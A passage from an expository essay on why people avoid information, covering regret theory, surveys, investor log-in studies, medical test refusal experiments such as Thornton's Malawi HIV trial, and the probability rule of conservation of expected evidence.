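People also turn down good news. A football fan who has recorded a match will ask friends not to tell her the score, even if her team won. In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), the psychologists Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero offer one theory of why people refuse both good and bad news. They assume that people imagine each possible answer, consider how much they would regret having learned it or having missed it, and then choose to learn the answer or not, depending on which choice could lead to less regret in its worst case.

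Suppose a woman of 50 could find out when she will die. Learning of an early death would make her life worse by 50 points, learning of an average lifespan would change nothing, and learning of a long life would make it better by 20. The most she can regret is 50 points if she asks and 20 if she doesn't, because she might miss good news, so she doesn't ask. The same reasoning applies to the football fan, who would lose the suspense by learning the score.

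Probabilities play no part in this rule. If the woman were 99% sure of a long life rather than an early death, she would gain about 19 points on average by asking, yet under the rule she still wouldn't ask. This makes the rule hard to accept as a general account of how people choose. But it would help explain why perceived threat doesn't predict avoidance, at least where threat means how likely a disease is. It would also help explain why Yaniv, Benador and Sagi found that how common a disease was made no difference to who wanted the test.

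The regret theory also differs from the mood view on timing. In the mood view, early news is the hardest to bear, whereas Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero expect people to refuse more as the event gets closer, because the possible answers matter more then. For example, a 20-year-old might lose 10 points from learning of an early death and gain 10 from learning of a long life, and so have no preference. In the meta-analysis, older people, who are nearer to most serious illnesses, avoided medical information very slightly less than younger people did (a correlation of −0.05). This doesn't support the regret theory, though older and younger people also differ in many other ways.

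To find out how common deliberate ignorance is, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero had interviewers question 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. The German answers, which the Spanish ones closely resembled, were:

| Question | Would not want to know |
|---|---|
| When your partner will die | 90% |
| When you will die | 88% |
| Whether your new marriage will end in divorce | 87% |
| The result of a recorded football match | 77% |
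| What you are getting for Christmas | 60% |
| Whether there is life after death | 57% |
| Whether a sapphire you bought is genuine | 49% |
| The sex of your unborn child | 40% |

Only 1% of the Germans wanted to know the answer to every question. These percentages don't show how often people refuse information in general, because Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero chose questions that seemed likely to provoke refusal, and no one can supply the date of a person's death. The sapphire question is also a poor example of deliberate ignorance. The test costs 50 euros and the buyer cannot return the stone, so declining the test is rational under standard economics.

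The survey supports the regret theory only weakly. The theory implies that cautious people, who prefer a sure sum to a gamble, should refuse information more often, and they did, but only by about four percentage points. As an explanation of why people refuse bad news, the theory also closely resembles the mood view, because regret is a feeling too. More usefully, the survey found that many people decline news they have no reason to dread. Those who refused one kind of pleasant news were barely more likely to refuse another, so a general distaste for information cannot explain these refusals.

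### When the answer would change nothing

Information is less useful to someone who distrusts its source. The woman deciding about treatment gained 8 points from a perfect test and 6 from one that was right nine times in ten. If she believes the clinic is right only seven times in ten, the test is worth 2 points to her. At six times in ten it is worth nothing, because no result would persuade her to go without treatment. She then has no reason to take the test, even if she isn't afraid of the result. Low self-efficacy and fatalism have a similar effect. A person who thinks she couldn't follow a treatment, or that the disease will take its course whatever she does, expects to make the same choices with or without the result. Distrust, low self-efficacy and fatalism, three of the main predictors in the meta-analysis, are therefore consistent with a patient who thinks the information would be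 useless to her.

Defenders of the mood view can point to the differences between diseases, which follow the order their view predicts. Avoidance is highest for Huntington and Alzheimer's disease, which doctors cannot cure, and lowest for diabetes, which they can usually manage. But this order is uncertain, because the intervals for diabetes and Huntington disease overlap and the studies sampled different groups, from students to members of affected families. Offer and colleagues expect that beliefs about curability matter but leave the question to future research.

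Even if the order is right, the standard account also predicts it, along with the gap that Yaniv, Benador and Sagi found between treatable and untreatable diseases. Suppose the woman's possible illness is incurable, so treatment does nothing for her if she is ill and still does a little harm if she is healthy. She will go without treatment whatever the test shows, so the value of even a perfect test falls from 8 points to zero. If the trip to the clinic subtracts even one point, she stays at home. People at risk of Huntington disease often cite the lack of a cure as a reason for not taking the test, which fits either account.

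A test for an incurable disease can still be useful. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero point out that someone who knew when her partner would die could decide how much to save, how to spend the remaining time and when to stop a gruelling treatment. A genetic result can also help someone decide whether to have children or when to retire. Someone who faces such decisions and refuses the test gives up valuable information, so uselessness is a poor explanation for the refusal.

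The two accounts are easiest to tell apart when learning the information takes no effort. A patient who thinks a test result is pointless will not mind if her doctor mentions it in passing, but one who dreads the result will stop him and may even pay him not to tell her.

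## Whether investors look away when markets fall

Checking an investment account online is free and takes about a minute, and the account provider records every log-in. Researchers can therefore see when investors look, instead of asking them whether they would. If the ostrich effect is real, investors should log in less after the market falls.

### Why an investor might put off looking

Karlsson and colleagues modelled an investor who has heard how the market did and can check her own portfolio now or later. Her portfolio follows the market but may have done a little better or worse. She will eventually learn the exact result either way.

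Looking affects an investor in three ways. First, a loss she has seen hurts more than one she only suspects, and a gain she has seen pleases her more. Second, looking speeds up the shift in her reference point, the level of wealth she is used to and measures gains and losses against. If she doesn't look, she keeps comparing her wealth with an outdated figure. Third, looking changes how willing she is to risk bad news, since a small disappointment matters less to someone well ahead than to someone just breaking even.

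If gains and losses of the same size matter equally to the investor, looking now beats waiting by (α − θ)*p*, where *p* is the market's return, α is the extra impact of looking, and θ is the share of the change she has not yet got used to if she waits. For example, if α is 0.5, θ is 0.2 and the market rises by 10, an investor who looks feels 1.5 × 10 = 15 now and, on average, nothing later. If she waits, she feels the 10 she has inferred and another 2 when she finds out, 12 in total, so she looks. If the market falls by 10, looking gives −15 and waiting gives −12, so she waits.

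To add the risk effect, suppose that losses matter twice as much to her as gains and that her portfolio is equally likely to have done 4 points better or 4 points worse than the market:

| Market | Looks now | Waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10 | 15 | 11 | Look |
| Flat | −3 | −2 | Wait |
| Down 10 | −30 | −25 | Wait |

When the market is flat, an investor waits to check her portfolio because looking would intensify her reaction to a surprise that is more likely to upset her than to please her by the same amount.

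The model also allows the opposite behaviour. If θ were 0.8 in the simpler version, she would still have so much to feel later that she would look at losses at once and put off looking at gains. Log-in records are needed to show which way people behave. An investor who might trade has an extra reason to look in any market, so Karlsson and colleagues expected log-ins to drop after falls but not to stop. If people looked only to trade, they should log in more after both large rises and large falls.

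### Swedish pensions and Vanguard accounts

Karlsson and colleagues tested this with daily counts of how often investors in Sweden and the United States logged in to their accounts. The Swedish data cover the part of the state pension that citizens invest themselves, from January 2002 to October 2004. People logged in about 10,900 times a day. Subtracting the number of changes they made to their investments leaves about 9,800 logins a day just to look. The American data come from the fund company Vanguard, whose clients logged in about 417,000 times a day between January 2006 and June 2008.

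The researchers compared each day's share index with its average over the previous four days. They adjusted for the day of the week, the amount of trading, and either a long-run trend or the previous day's log-ins. When the index was one percentage point higher relative to that average, Swedes looked 120 to 140 more times, just over 1% of the daily average. Vanguard's clients logged in 18,000 to 23,000 more times, or about 4% to 6%. The American result was clear in both versions of the analysis, but the Swedish one was marginal in the version with a trend.

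Daily totals cannot show whether many people changed their behaviour slightly or a few changed it a lot. In both countries, investors checked their accounts less in flat or falling markets than in rising ones, as the model predicts. Karlsson and colleagues also expected more checking in flat markets than in sharply falling ones, but the evidence for this was mixed.

### Following individual investors

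Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, followed 100,000 individual Vanguard retirement accounts through 2007 and 2008. They chose investors who received no paper statements, so that log-ins would capture most of the times people checked their accounts. Over the two years, the median investor logged in on 36 days and traded on one.

Total log-ins were 9.5% lower on the day after a fall in the Dow Jones index of American shares. The drop was still about 8% after the researchers allowed for front-page news about the market, expected volatility, and whether the Dow had fallen over the previous week and month. Falls over those longer periods each lowered log-ins by about a further 4%. Investors also logged in less when they had reason to expect a volatile market.

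Investors differed widely from the average. About 54% logged in less after falls, 43% logged in more, and the rest never logged in. For most people the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Among the 13,862 for whom it was statistically clear, 79% looked less after falls. The other 21% were about 2,900 people, and a test of this kind would flag roughly 2,400 in each direction even if nobody responded to the market. There may therefore be few investors who really prefer to look after a fall, but the nearly 11,000 who looked less are far more than chance would produce. People who looked away in 2007 also tended to do so in 2008 (a correlation of 0.39), which suggests a fairly stable habit.

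### What happens in a crash

Sharp falls reverse the pattern. Sicherman and colleagues found that investors logged in less after a modest daily fall than after a day with no change, but more once the fall exceeded about 3%. For falls over a month, the threshold was about 6%. Many investors checked their accounts during the crisis of late 2008, when the news left little doubt about what they would find. Even those who usually looked away did so less after extreme falls.

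Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014), in *The meerkat effect*, had already reported that investors checked their portfolios more often after large daily market movements in either direction, and they rejected the ostrich effect on that basis. Sicherman and colleagues reply that this study used a much smaller sample and that some of its weekly results do fit the ostrich effect. They think both patterns are real and that different motives dominate in ordinary and extreme markets. Their own evidence on crashes comes from only a few days, mostly in one crisis. The 2020 crash may have been different again. Guideline, which runs retirement plans, reported on its blog that log-ins stayed within their normal range during that crash, although it has an interest in describing its customers as calm.

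The reversal is a problem for any theory in which worse news always keeps more people away. It fits information-gap theory better, which holds that people face bad news when they can't stop thinking about it anyway. It would also make sense if investors thought a crash might require them to act.

### Bank balances in Iceland

Nearly everyone has a bank account, though most people have no share portfolio. In *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel (2017) studied 11,699 Icelanders who used a program that shows all their bank accounts and cards in one place. The records, from 2011 to 2017, included income, spending, balances and log-ins. Olafsson and Pagel compared each person with themselves at other times, allowing for the day of the week, the day of the month, holidays and the person's own monthly pattern.

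People logged in more often when they had more money. They logged in on about 3% of days on average, and were nearly twice as likely to log in when their savings were highest as when they were lowest. For the current account, the increase from the lowest balance to the highest was about 50%. Log-ins dropped when the balance went from just above zero to just below it, and fell further as the overdraft grew.

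They were also about 37% more likely to log in at least once on payday, and about 62% more likely to log in at least twice. Wages arrived at the start of the day, so a second login revealed little new information. Icelandic employers move payday when it falls on a weekend or holiday, so Olafsson and Pagel could separate the effect of being paid from the effect of the date.

People who are careful with money have more reason to check their accounts when they are nearly out of it, so these results are hard to explain by usefulness alone. But the pleasure of seeing a healthy balance, a form of anticipatory utility, could raise log-ins in good times even if nobody minded looking in bad times. The investor studies have the same ambiguity, because no one knows how often people would look if the news didn't affect their mood.

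### Other reasons not to log in

The retirement data are evidence against the idea that investors stay away after a fall because they have less reason to trade. Investors who logged in after a fall were about 13% more likely to trade than those who logged in after a rise, and the total number who traded did not drop significantly, so the missing visits were mostly ones that would not have led to a trade. The Icelandic program only displayed people's money, so nobody could have logged in to move it.

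News coverage could also explain some of the ostrich effect if journalists write more about the market when it rises. Each additional front-page story in the *New York Times* or *Wall Street Journal* was associated with about 4% more log-ins, but most of the effect remained after controlling for these stories.

People who owned no shares provide a better test of whether news coverage or routine explains the pattern. Sicherman and colleagues found 66,468 retirement accounts held by such people, who saw the same headlines and had the same working week as everyone else, but for whom a falling share market was not bad news for their savings. Among those who ever logged in, 57% did so more often after the Dow fell, whereas 55% of the main sample did so less often. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that bondholders may enjoy seeing shareholders do worse, or that bond prices were rising when share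 prices fell. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because no more bondholders showed a statistically clear pattern than chance would produce. Still, the bondholders did not show the usual drop in logins after the market fell, which makes headlines and habit poor explanations for that drop.

The effort of attending to information, which accounted for much of the apparent avoidance in the experiments with two strangers, is another weak explanation here, because logging in takes the same effort after a fall as after a rise.

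### Avoiding a loss one already knows about

The most important alternative explanation is that people already know roughly what they will see. An investor with £100,000 in a fund that tracks the market hears that the market has fallen by 5%, and knows without looking that she has about £95,000. This cannot explain why people log in less after falls than after rises, because she can do the same sum after a rise. But it does mean that if she avoids logging in after a fall, she is avoiding the sight of a loss she already knows about.

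In Iceland, prior knowledge might even produce the pattern, since people who are short of money may keep closer track of it in their heads and have less need to check. Olafsson and Pagel reply that such people should then respond more strongly to payday, but they respond less. This reply isn't decisive, because someone who knows exactly when her wages arrive has little need to confirm it. The drop in log-ins when balances are just below zero suggests that people knew whether their balance was negative before they looked.

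In *Attention Utility* (2025), Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues tried to distinguish not wanting to think about something from not wanting to know it. They used Barclays Stockbroking records for about 97,000 British accounts between 2012 and 2016, and looked at the days after an investor bought a share. If the share had risen the day before, the investor was 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in, from a base of about 45%. The difference fell to 1.5 points after they adjusted for the market and the rest of her portfolio. They argue that since the gain affected her decision to log in, she must already have known about it. But she might have known only that the share was up, and logged in to find out by how much.

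Weekends and holidays provide a cleaner test because prices don't move while the market is closed, so an investor who looks on Saturday learns nothing by looking again on Sunday. Investors who had already looked once during a closure were about 5% more likely to look again if the share they had bought most recently had risen just before the market closed. Sicherman and colleagues had found the same pattern in American retirement accounts, where more people looked on both days of a weekend after a good week.

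Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,780 British investors. They emailed each investor the six-month record of their largest shareholding and offered £1 for completing a survey about it. About 26% of investors whose share had fallen took the survey, compared with about 31% of those whose share had risen. In a second experiment, doubling the payment to £2 had a smaller effect on participation than owning a share that had gained. In a third, with American investors, some emails left out the exact figures and promised them to anyone who took the survey. The promise did not noticeably increase participation.

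These experiments are good evidence that people avoid dwelling on losses they know about, but weaker evidence that they don't also avoid information. Everyone in the third experiment could see from the email whether the share had risen or fallen, so the survey offered only details, and the estimated effect of offering them was imprecise. Some people may also have declined because they didn't want to explain a bad investment to a researcher.

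### What investors who look away believe

An investor who avoids only the sight of a loss keeps nearly the same beliefs as one who looks, even in the model by Karlsson and colleagues. In that model, an investor who waits to look uses the market's return as her estimate of her own, which is correct on average. This estimate is less precise than the figure in her account, but no more optimistic. Her reference point is out of date, but it represents the wealth she is used to rather than the wealth she believes she has.

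Looking away can still leave people ignorant of other things. At Barclays, investors whose newest share had fallen were less likely to trade their other shares, and this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether they had logged in. By staying away to avoid seeing a loss they already knew about, investors also missed information about the rest of their portfolio. Someone who stays away for months may completely lose track of what her investments are worth, particularly if they do not follow the market closely.

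None of these studies recorded what the people who stayed away thought their money was worth. Quispe–Torreblanca and colleagues checked whether participants knew how their share had done, but only among those who agreed to take the survey. Measuring beliefs requires asking people, and Stanford's business school describes surveys of investors around the crash of March 2020 in which those who had been most optimistic beforehand were the most active sellers. Log-in records show that many investors look modestly less after ordinary bad news, even when looking is free, but they don't show whether an investor who stays away is too hopeful about her losses, too gloomy, or about right.

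## Whether dread explains the refusal of free medical tests

An investor who doesn't check her account after a bad week usually has a fair idea of what is in it, but a person who refuses a blood test does not know the result. If the test is also free, private and convenient, there are few reasons to refuse it besides dread. Several researchers have tried to create those conditions or looked for places where they already exist.

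### Paying not to know about herpes

Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, offered 194 students in Claremont, California, tests for the two herpes viruses. HSV-1 usually causes cold sores and HSV-2 usually causes genital herpes. Neither has a cure, and 93% of the students thought HSV-2 was worse to have. The students read about both viruses and saw photographs of the sores. For each virus, they then chose whether to take the test and earn $11 or skip it and earn $1.

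Students could not avoid the needle by refusing the test, because they would still give blood and the researchers would throw the sample away. An independent laboratory would send the result only to the student, and anyone who tested positive would get free counselling from a doctor.

The stakes were smaller than they sound. Only about one student in ten would actually give blood, and then only one of six choices would count, so refusing a test cost about 17 cents on average. The instructions did tell students to answer as if they would be giving blood. (In NPR's *Why We Think Ignorance Is Bliss, Even When It Hurts Our Health* (2014), Ganguly describes every student giving blood, but the written instructions put the chance at one in ten.)

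In all, 6.7% of the students refused the HSV-1 test and 11.9% refused the HSV-2 test. The better-known figures, which Golman and colleagues quote, are 5% and 16%. Those come from the half of the sample who answered the herpes questions before an unrelated lottery task instead of after it. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Task that came first | Students | Refused HSV-1 test | Refused HSV-2 test |
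|---|---|---|---|
| Herpes | 96 | 5 | 15 |
| Lottery | 98 | 8 | 8 |
| Both groups | 194 | 13 | 23 |

The finding that students were three times as likely to refuse the more frightening test therefore rests on 15 refusals against 5. The other half of the sample showed no difference. The two halves may differ only by chance, so the combined figures are safer to use.

Other choices in the experiment are better evidence that the refusers feared HSV-2 in particular. When they had to take one of the two tests, 13 of 21 refusers gave up $10 to get the HSV-1 test, and three gave up $10 to get the HSV-2 test. The refusers were also a small group compared with the 54 students who gave up $10 to be tested when the payments were reversed.

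The students later answered a questionnaire about whether they would like to know if they had herpes. Of the 25 who had refused at least one test, 15 said yes, which suggests that some had misread the choices or changed their minds. Nine of the other ten ticked "unnecessary stress or anxiety" as a reason. Five were worried that other people would find out, and four did not want to feel responsible for infecting anyone. So only nine people, just under 5% of the sample, gave up money to avoid a test and also named distress as a reason.

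Many more students disliked the idea of knowing but accepted the tests anyway. Of the 33 in the whole sample who said they would rather not know, 23 had accepted both tests and the money.

### Shame, and an illness nobody has

People may still have social reasons to refuse a private test. One is strategic ignorance, since a student who tests positive may feel that she has to tell her next partner. Another may be shame. In *Potential moral stigma and reactions to sexually transmitted diseases* (2007), people became less interested in getting tested for a disease when researchers added unprotected sex to a list of otherwise innocent ways to catch it. Students may therefore have refused the HSV-2 test more often because of how people catch the virus, even if they were no more afraid of the sores. Someone who refuses a test because she dreads feeling ashamed is still protecting her mood, but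 reassuring her about the symptoms would not help.

The third experiment in *Fantasy and Dread* avoided the problem by using an imaginary genetic disease with no cure. The 236 participants rated their fear of its two forms at 4.4 and 6.1 on a seven-point scale. The extra fear made almost no difference on average. For each form, 58% wanted the test promptly, while 16% avoided it for the milder form and 15% for the worse one. Some people, however, put off the test longer for the worse form.

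How much participants feared the disease had no clear effect on when they chose to be tested. But those who expected to keep it out of their minds put off the test much longer, as information-gap theory predicts. An imaginary disease is easier to forget than a real one, so the experiment may exaggerate how many people would delay.

People who do refuse a test out of dread may be overestimating how bad a positive result would make them feel. *The psychosocial impact of testing individuals with no history of genital herpes* followed clinic patients who had never had symptoms, and found no lasting psychological harm among those who learned they carried HSV-2. At both follow-up visits, these patients considered genital herpes less traumatic than patients without the virus did. All the patients in the study had asked for a test, so they may have been hardier than people who refuse one.

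### When doctors can do nothing

In 2006 the psychologists Erica Dawson, Kenneth Savitsky and David Dunning tested whether people avoid information because a disease is untreatable. According to HealthDay's *People Shun Help for Illnesses They View as 'Untreatable'* (2006), they told participants in one experiment that they were at risk of alopecia areata, a real condition that causes hair loss but does not threaten general health. Some participants heard that doctors could treat it, and others that doctors could not.

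People in the second group were less likely to ask for a conclusive genetic test or to volunteer for a future study of the disease. They also avoided looking at a brochure about it when they were alone. Since the disease was the same for everyone, the difference came from their beliefs about treatment. This improves on surveys that compare different diseases, which vary in many other ways.

The standard account also predicts less interest in the genetic test, but it has a harder time explaining less interest in the brochure. Reading the brochure took little effort, nobody was watching, and a person who has just heard that she may lose her hair would normally be curious. But she might have decided that a brochure about an untreatable condition wouldn't help her, so the result favours the mood view without settling the matter.

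According to Pharmaceutical Business Review, the team thought people could be more likely to avoid testing for more serious diseases. That is possible, but a serious diagnosis also gives people more to plan for, and people refused testing for the more frightening form of the imaginary disease no more often than for the milder one.

### Ten cents in Malawi

The strongest evidence against dread as a general explanation comes from a large randomised trial with real HIV tests. Thornton (2008), in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, studied 2,812 people in rural Malawi who had accepted a free test at home in 2004. About 6% had the virus. Most had little prospect of treatment, so if dread explained refusal, many should have preferred not to know.

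Two to four months later, people could collect their results from tents that Thornton's team had placed at random, on average two kilometres from their homes. When tested, each person had drawn a token from a bag. About a fifth drew a zero, and the rest won a voucher worth up to $3, which they could cash only after hearing a result. The average voucher, counting the zeros, was worth about a day's wage.

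Of those who drew a zero, 34% came for their results. Attendance was 43 percentage points higher among people with any voucher. Thornton's equation for how attendance varied with the amount gives these estimates:

| Voucher | Increase in attendance over no voucher |
|---|---|
| 10 cents | 25 points |
| $1 | 43 points |
| $2 | 51 points |
| $3 | 47 points |

Ten cents was about a tenth of a day's wage, which seems too little to persuade someone who was terrified of the result. It persuaded about a quarter of the sample, so whatever had been keeping those people away must have been weak. One woman who had drawn a zero explained why she stayed at home: "I knew that there was nothing for me there."

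Distance mattered much less than money. People who lived more than 1.5 kilometres from a tent were 3.8 percentage points less likely to come than those who lived closer. But the team had to move several tents that were more than nine kilometres from people's homes, because nobody had visited them for days.

Thornton also asked people how likely they thought they were to have HIV, and whether they expected treatment to reach their area within five years. Neither answer predicted who came. The finding on perceived risk agrees with the medical studies in which perceived threat did not predict avoidance. The finding on treatment is harder to reconcile with the alopecia experiment, although expecting a drug within five years is very different from having one now. People who had HIV were about 5.5 percentage points less likely to come, which could reflect fear, but some may have been too ill to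 travel.

### Whether a payment is also an excuse

Besides paying for the walk, a voucher can also give people an excuse to go. In a village, a person seen entering an HIV tent may look as if she has something to worry about, but with a voucher she can tell her neighbours that she is there for the money. Thornton accepts that the payments may have worked partly in this way. If so, a ten-cent voucher could draw in someone who would otherwise need far more than ten cents to risk the gossip.

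Two of her results support the reply. In Balaka, a mostly Muslim district where women had less freedom to travel, men were more likely than women to come without a voucher, but the gap disappeared among people with vouchers. Ten cents is unlikely to have been worth so much more to women than to men, but women may have placed more value on having a reason to leave the house.

The estimates in the table are also consistent with people using the voucher as an excuse to go. The first ten cents raised attendance by 25 percentage points, and the next ninety cents raised it by only 18. If people were simply weighing money against dread, many of them must have been very close to coming anyway. If having any voucher at all gave people a reason to go, we would expect a big jump at the smallest amount. Another possible cause is that people who drew a zero stayed away because they felt unlucky or cheated.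 Thornton thinks this effect was small but could not measure it, because everyone took part in the draw.

The excuse explanation defends stigma better than dread as a reason for refusal. A voucher doesn't make a positive result less frightening, and people had to hear their result before they could cash it. The voucher could still give a frightened person a private excuse, by letting her think of the trip as an errand rather than a decision to find out. But if dread can be overcome that easily, it is a weak obstacle, however unpleasant it feels.

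About a fifth of the people with vouchers never collected their results. That group includes anyone whose dread outweighed the payment, but also people who were ill, away from home or busy in the fields, since the results arrived during planting season in two of the three districts. The trial also left out the 9% of people who had refused the test. Their beliefs about whether they had HIV were no different from anyone else's, but they may have included the most frightened people.

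### A colleague's diagnosis

Usually a medical test is routine and nobody offers money, which wasn't the case for the students or the villagers. The economists Ritesh Banerjee and Giulio Zanella studied a more typical case, in work that Banerjee describes in Hidden Brain's *You 2.0*. They had records for about 3,000 women aged 50 to 64 at a large American company that offered free mammograms at work every year. The company booked the appointments and sent reminders, and the waits were short.

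When a woman at the company was diagnosed with breast cancer, the women who worked near her became less likely to have a mammogram that year and for at least two more years. The drop was largest among those who sat closest to her, and it was larger when the cancer was at a late stage.

Dread would produce this pattern, and cost or effort cannot easily explain it. A standard decision maker who saw a colleague fall ill should, if anything, become keener on screening, since the illness would remind her that the risk was real. However, the diagnoses were not randomly assigned, and a late-stage cancer in an office where everyone could have a yearly mammogram might persuade colleagues that mammograms do not work. They would then be skipping the test because they considered it useless, and might not be afraid of it.

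The herpes experiment cannot show whether frightening health campaigns put people off testing, because every student saw the same photographs, though Ganguly concludes from it that they may. The psychologist Dolores Albarracín and her colleagues analysed about 250 studies of frightening messages and found that they generally work. She told Hidden Brain that they work best for things people do only once, such as getting a vaccine, because the fear soon fades. Frightening messages may therefore do less to persuade people to have a mammogram every year.

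### Whether some people are ostriches by nature

If refusal came from a general timidity about bad news, people who avoid one kind of information should avoid other kinds too. Emily Ho, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein published a questionnaire in 2021 to measure this. Respondents read about situations in which they could learn something useful but possibly unpleasant, and say whether they would want to know. The situations concern health, money and what other people think of them, such as their risk of a disease, how well an investment they passed up has done, or what people really thought of a speech they gave. Scientific American reports that a substantial minority of one group of 380 people strongly preferred not to know.

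Ho and colleagues found that a person's answers were fairly stable over time and helped predict real choices about whether to receive information. But the same person could want to know about her health and not about her money. Avoidance in one area therefore gives some indication of avoidance in another, but it is weak evidence that someone avoids information in general.

The herpes experiment supports the same conclusion. Ganguly and Tasoff asked students how they usually dealt with stress, including whether they tried to forget what had happened or refused to believe it. Students who coped in these ways were somewhat more likely to refuse the HSV-1 test, but no more likely to refuse the HSV-2 test, where a habit of avoidance should have mattered most.

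Children seem to start avoiding information early, and for several reasons at about the same age. Radhika Santhanagopalan, Jane Risen and Katherine Kinzler (2025) gave children imaginary situations that matched five motives: avoiding bad feelings, protecting their self-image, protecting their beliefs, protecting their tastes, and acting selfishly without looking selfish. According to the University of Chicago's *Origins of the 'Ostrich Effect'*, children aged 5 and 6 mostly wanted the information, while those aged 7 to 10 were much more likely to avoid it. The older children did not want to watch a video about why their favourite sweets were bad for their teeth but were happy to watch one about their least favourite, which rules out simple boredom with dental advice.

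The exception was competence, where children of all ages were willing to find out that they had done badly on a test. Santhanagopalan suggests that schools teach children they can improve with work, so a bad mark is useful to them. Her explanation is untested, but it is similar to the finding that adults who feel able to manage their health avoid less medical information.

In another experiment, children chose between two buckets of stickers. They could see which bucket held more stickers for them, but not how many each held for their partner. Looking was free, but older children were more likely to choose not to. Like the adults who played for dollars, they could then take the bucket that was better for them without knowing whether it was unfair to their partner. The hidden information didn't threaten the children, so even at this age dread is only one of the reasons for not looking.

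### How many refuse from dread, and what changes their minds

The best estimates suggest that few people turn down a real medical result out of dread. Just under 5% of the Claremont students gave up money to avoid a herpes test and cited distress. In a survey of more than 2,200 Americans at high risk of HIV, described by Golman and colleagues, 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result. Of these, 23% said they had been afraid to, which is about 4% of everyone tested. Some people will not admit to fear or do not recognise it in themselves, so the true figure could be two or three times as high. If every student who refused the HSV-2 test did so from dread, the figure for students would be 12%. Even that is well below the roughly 30% of people across all studies who avoid medical information or say they would.

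These figures apply to people who had already agreed to a test or to an experiment about testing. Dread may be more common among people who never visit a clinic, and when the disease is more serious than herpes.

Much of the remaining refusal disappears when the result is easier to get. Thornton notes that about 65% of people tested at African clinics came back for their results, but when clinics offered rapid tests, with an answer on the same visit, nearly everyone stayed to hear it, even though anyone frightened could have left. Tasoff proposes in Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing* (2014) that doctors should include tests for high-risk patients in the yearly check-up, so that nobody has to ask for one. However, even booked appointments did not bring everyone in for the workplace mammograms.

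Asking people to think about the decision may also help, and is easy to do. In three studies, Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd asked people to consider their reasons for wanting or not wanting a medical result. Medical Xpress' *Contemplation increases willingness to follow up with the doctor* (2013) reports that this made them more willing to receive it. If refusal were usually a settled judgement that the news would hurt more than it helped, a few minutes' thought should not change it so easily.

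People persuaded to learn their test results may still do little with them. In Malawi, sexually active people with HIV who had heard their results were three times as likely to buy condoms two months later as those who had not, but they bought only two more on average. Those who learned that they did not have the virus bought no more than before. *HIV Testing, Subjective Beliefs and Economic Behavior* (Thornton, 2012) found that hearing the result changed people's beliefs about whether they were infected, but that this effect had disappeared two years later. The villagers generally overestimated their chance of having HIV, so many of those who never collected their results probably missed good news.

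## Whether not looking makes an estimate too low

The villagers in Malawi generally worried too much, but people who complain that someone refuses to look at a danger nearly always mean that he underestimates it. It follows fairly clearly from probability theory that refusing evidence does not by itself make estimates too low on average, but several mistakes that can accompany a refusal do.

### What a person can expect from looking

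Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 20% chance that her boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, and she has a detector in a drawer. The detector sounds 80% of the time if there is a leak and 20% of the time if there isn't. Of 100 such tenants, 20 have a leak, and 16 of them would hear an alarm. Of the 80 without a leak, 16 would hear a false alarm. An alarm should raise her estimate to 16 in 32, or 50%, and silence should lower it to 4 in 68, or 5.9%.

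| | Hear an alarm | Hear nothing | Average estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants with a leak | 80% | 20% | 41% |
| Tenants without a leak | 20% | 80% | 15% |
| All tenants | 32% | 68% | 20% |

The average in the bottom row is the estimate they all started with. This holds for any evidence and any coherent person, meaning someone whose probabilities fit together: the posterior she should expect equals her prior. Write *H* for the claim and *E* for the evidence:

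P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E)

The right side is her average posterior. It equals the prior because, if *H* is true, it is true either with *E* or without it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, named the rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee complained in 1631 that courts took both fear and calm as proof of an accused woman's guilt. Under the rule, if fear is evidence of guilt, calm must be evidence of innocence.

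A tenant who leaves the detector in the drawer keeps her estimate of a leak at 20%. If there is a leak, tenants who use the detector end up at 41% on average, so she is 21 points too low. If there is no leak, they end up at 15% on average, so she is 5 points too high. The second error is four times as likely and about a quarter of the size, so the errors cancel on average. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* shows the same balance for a claim that starts at 50%: if people who look would rise to 60% on average when it is true, they must fall to 40% on average when it is false. Refusing to look therefore leaves an estimate too low only if the danger is real. It makes the tenant's estimate less accurate, because that estimate stays the same whether or not there is a leak.

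Under the rule, the expected change in belief is zero, but one direction can still be more likely than the other. The tenant has a 68% chance of being less worried after she looks, so she can honestly expect reassurance. Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) gives the extreme case of someone nearly certain of a universal law, who expects almost every observation to make her slightly surer. A small chance of a counterexample that would destroy her belief offsets those gains.

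A person's current estimate limits how likely she should think it is that her estimate will rise to a given level. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works out some of these limits in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone whose risk estimate is 1% should give herself at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. If she thought a rise to 10% was more likely than that, her average expected future estimate would be above her current 1%. By the same reasoning, the tenant has at most a one in four chance of ever reaching 80%.

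### When people stop looking

People usually look at some of the evidence and then decide whether to look at more. Suppose each tenant can borrow a second detector, as accurate as the first and independent of it, and many borrow it only if the first one sounds. Two alarms raise a tenant's estimate to 80%, and an alarm followed by silence returns it to 20%. The first row below is for tenants who always check both detectors, and the other rows are for tenants who stop early.

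| When they check the second detector | End below 20% | End at 20% | End above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 52% (at 1.5%) | 32% | 16% (at 80%) |
| Only after an alarm | 68% (at 5.9%) | 16% | 16% (at 80%) |
| Only after silence | 52% (at 1.5%) | 16% | 32% (at 50%) |

The average estimate is 20% in every row, but the median in the middle row is 5.9%, less than a third of the 20% everyone started with. So most people can look at less evidence than the worried minority and end up with low estimates of a danger without anyone having made a mistake.

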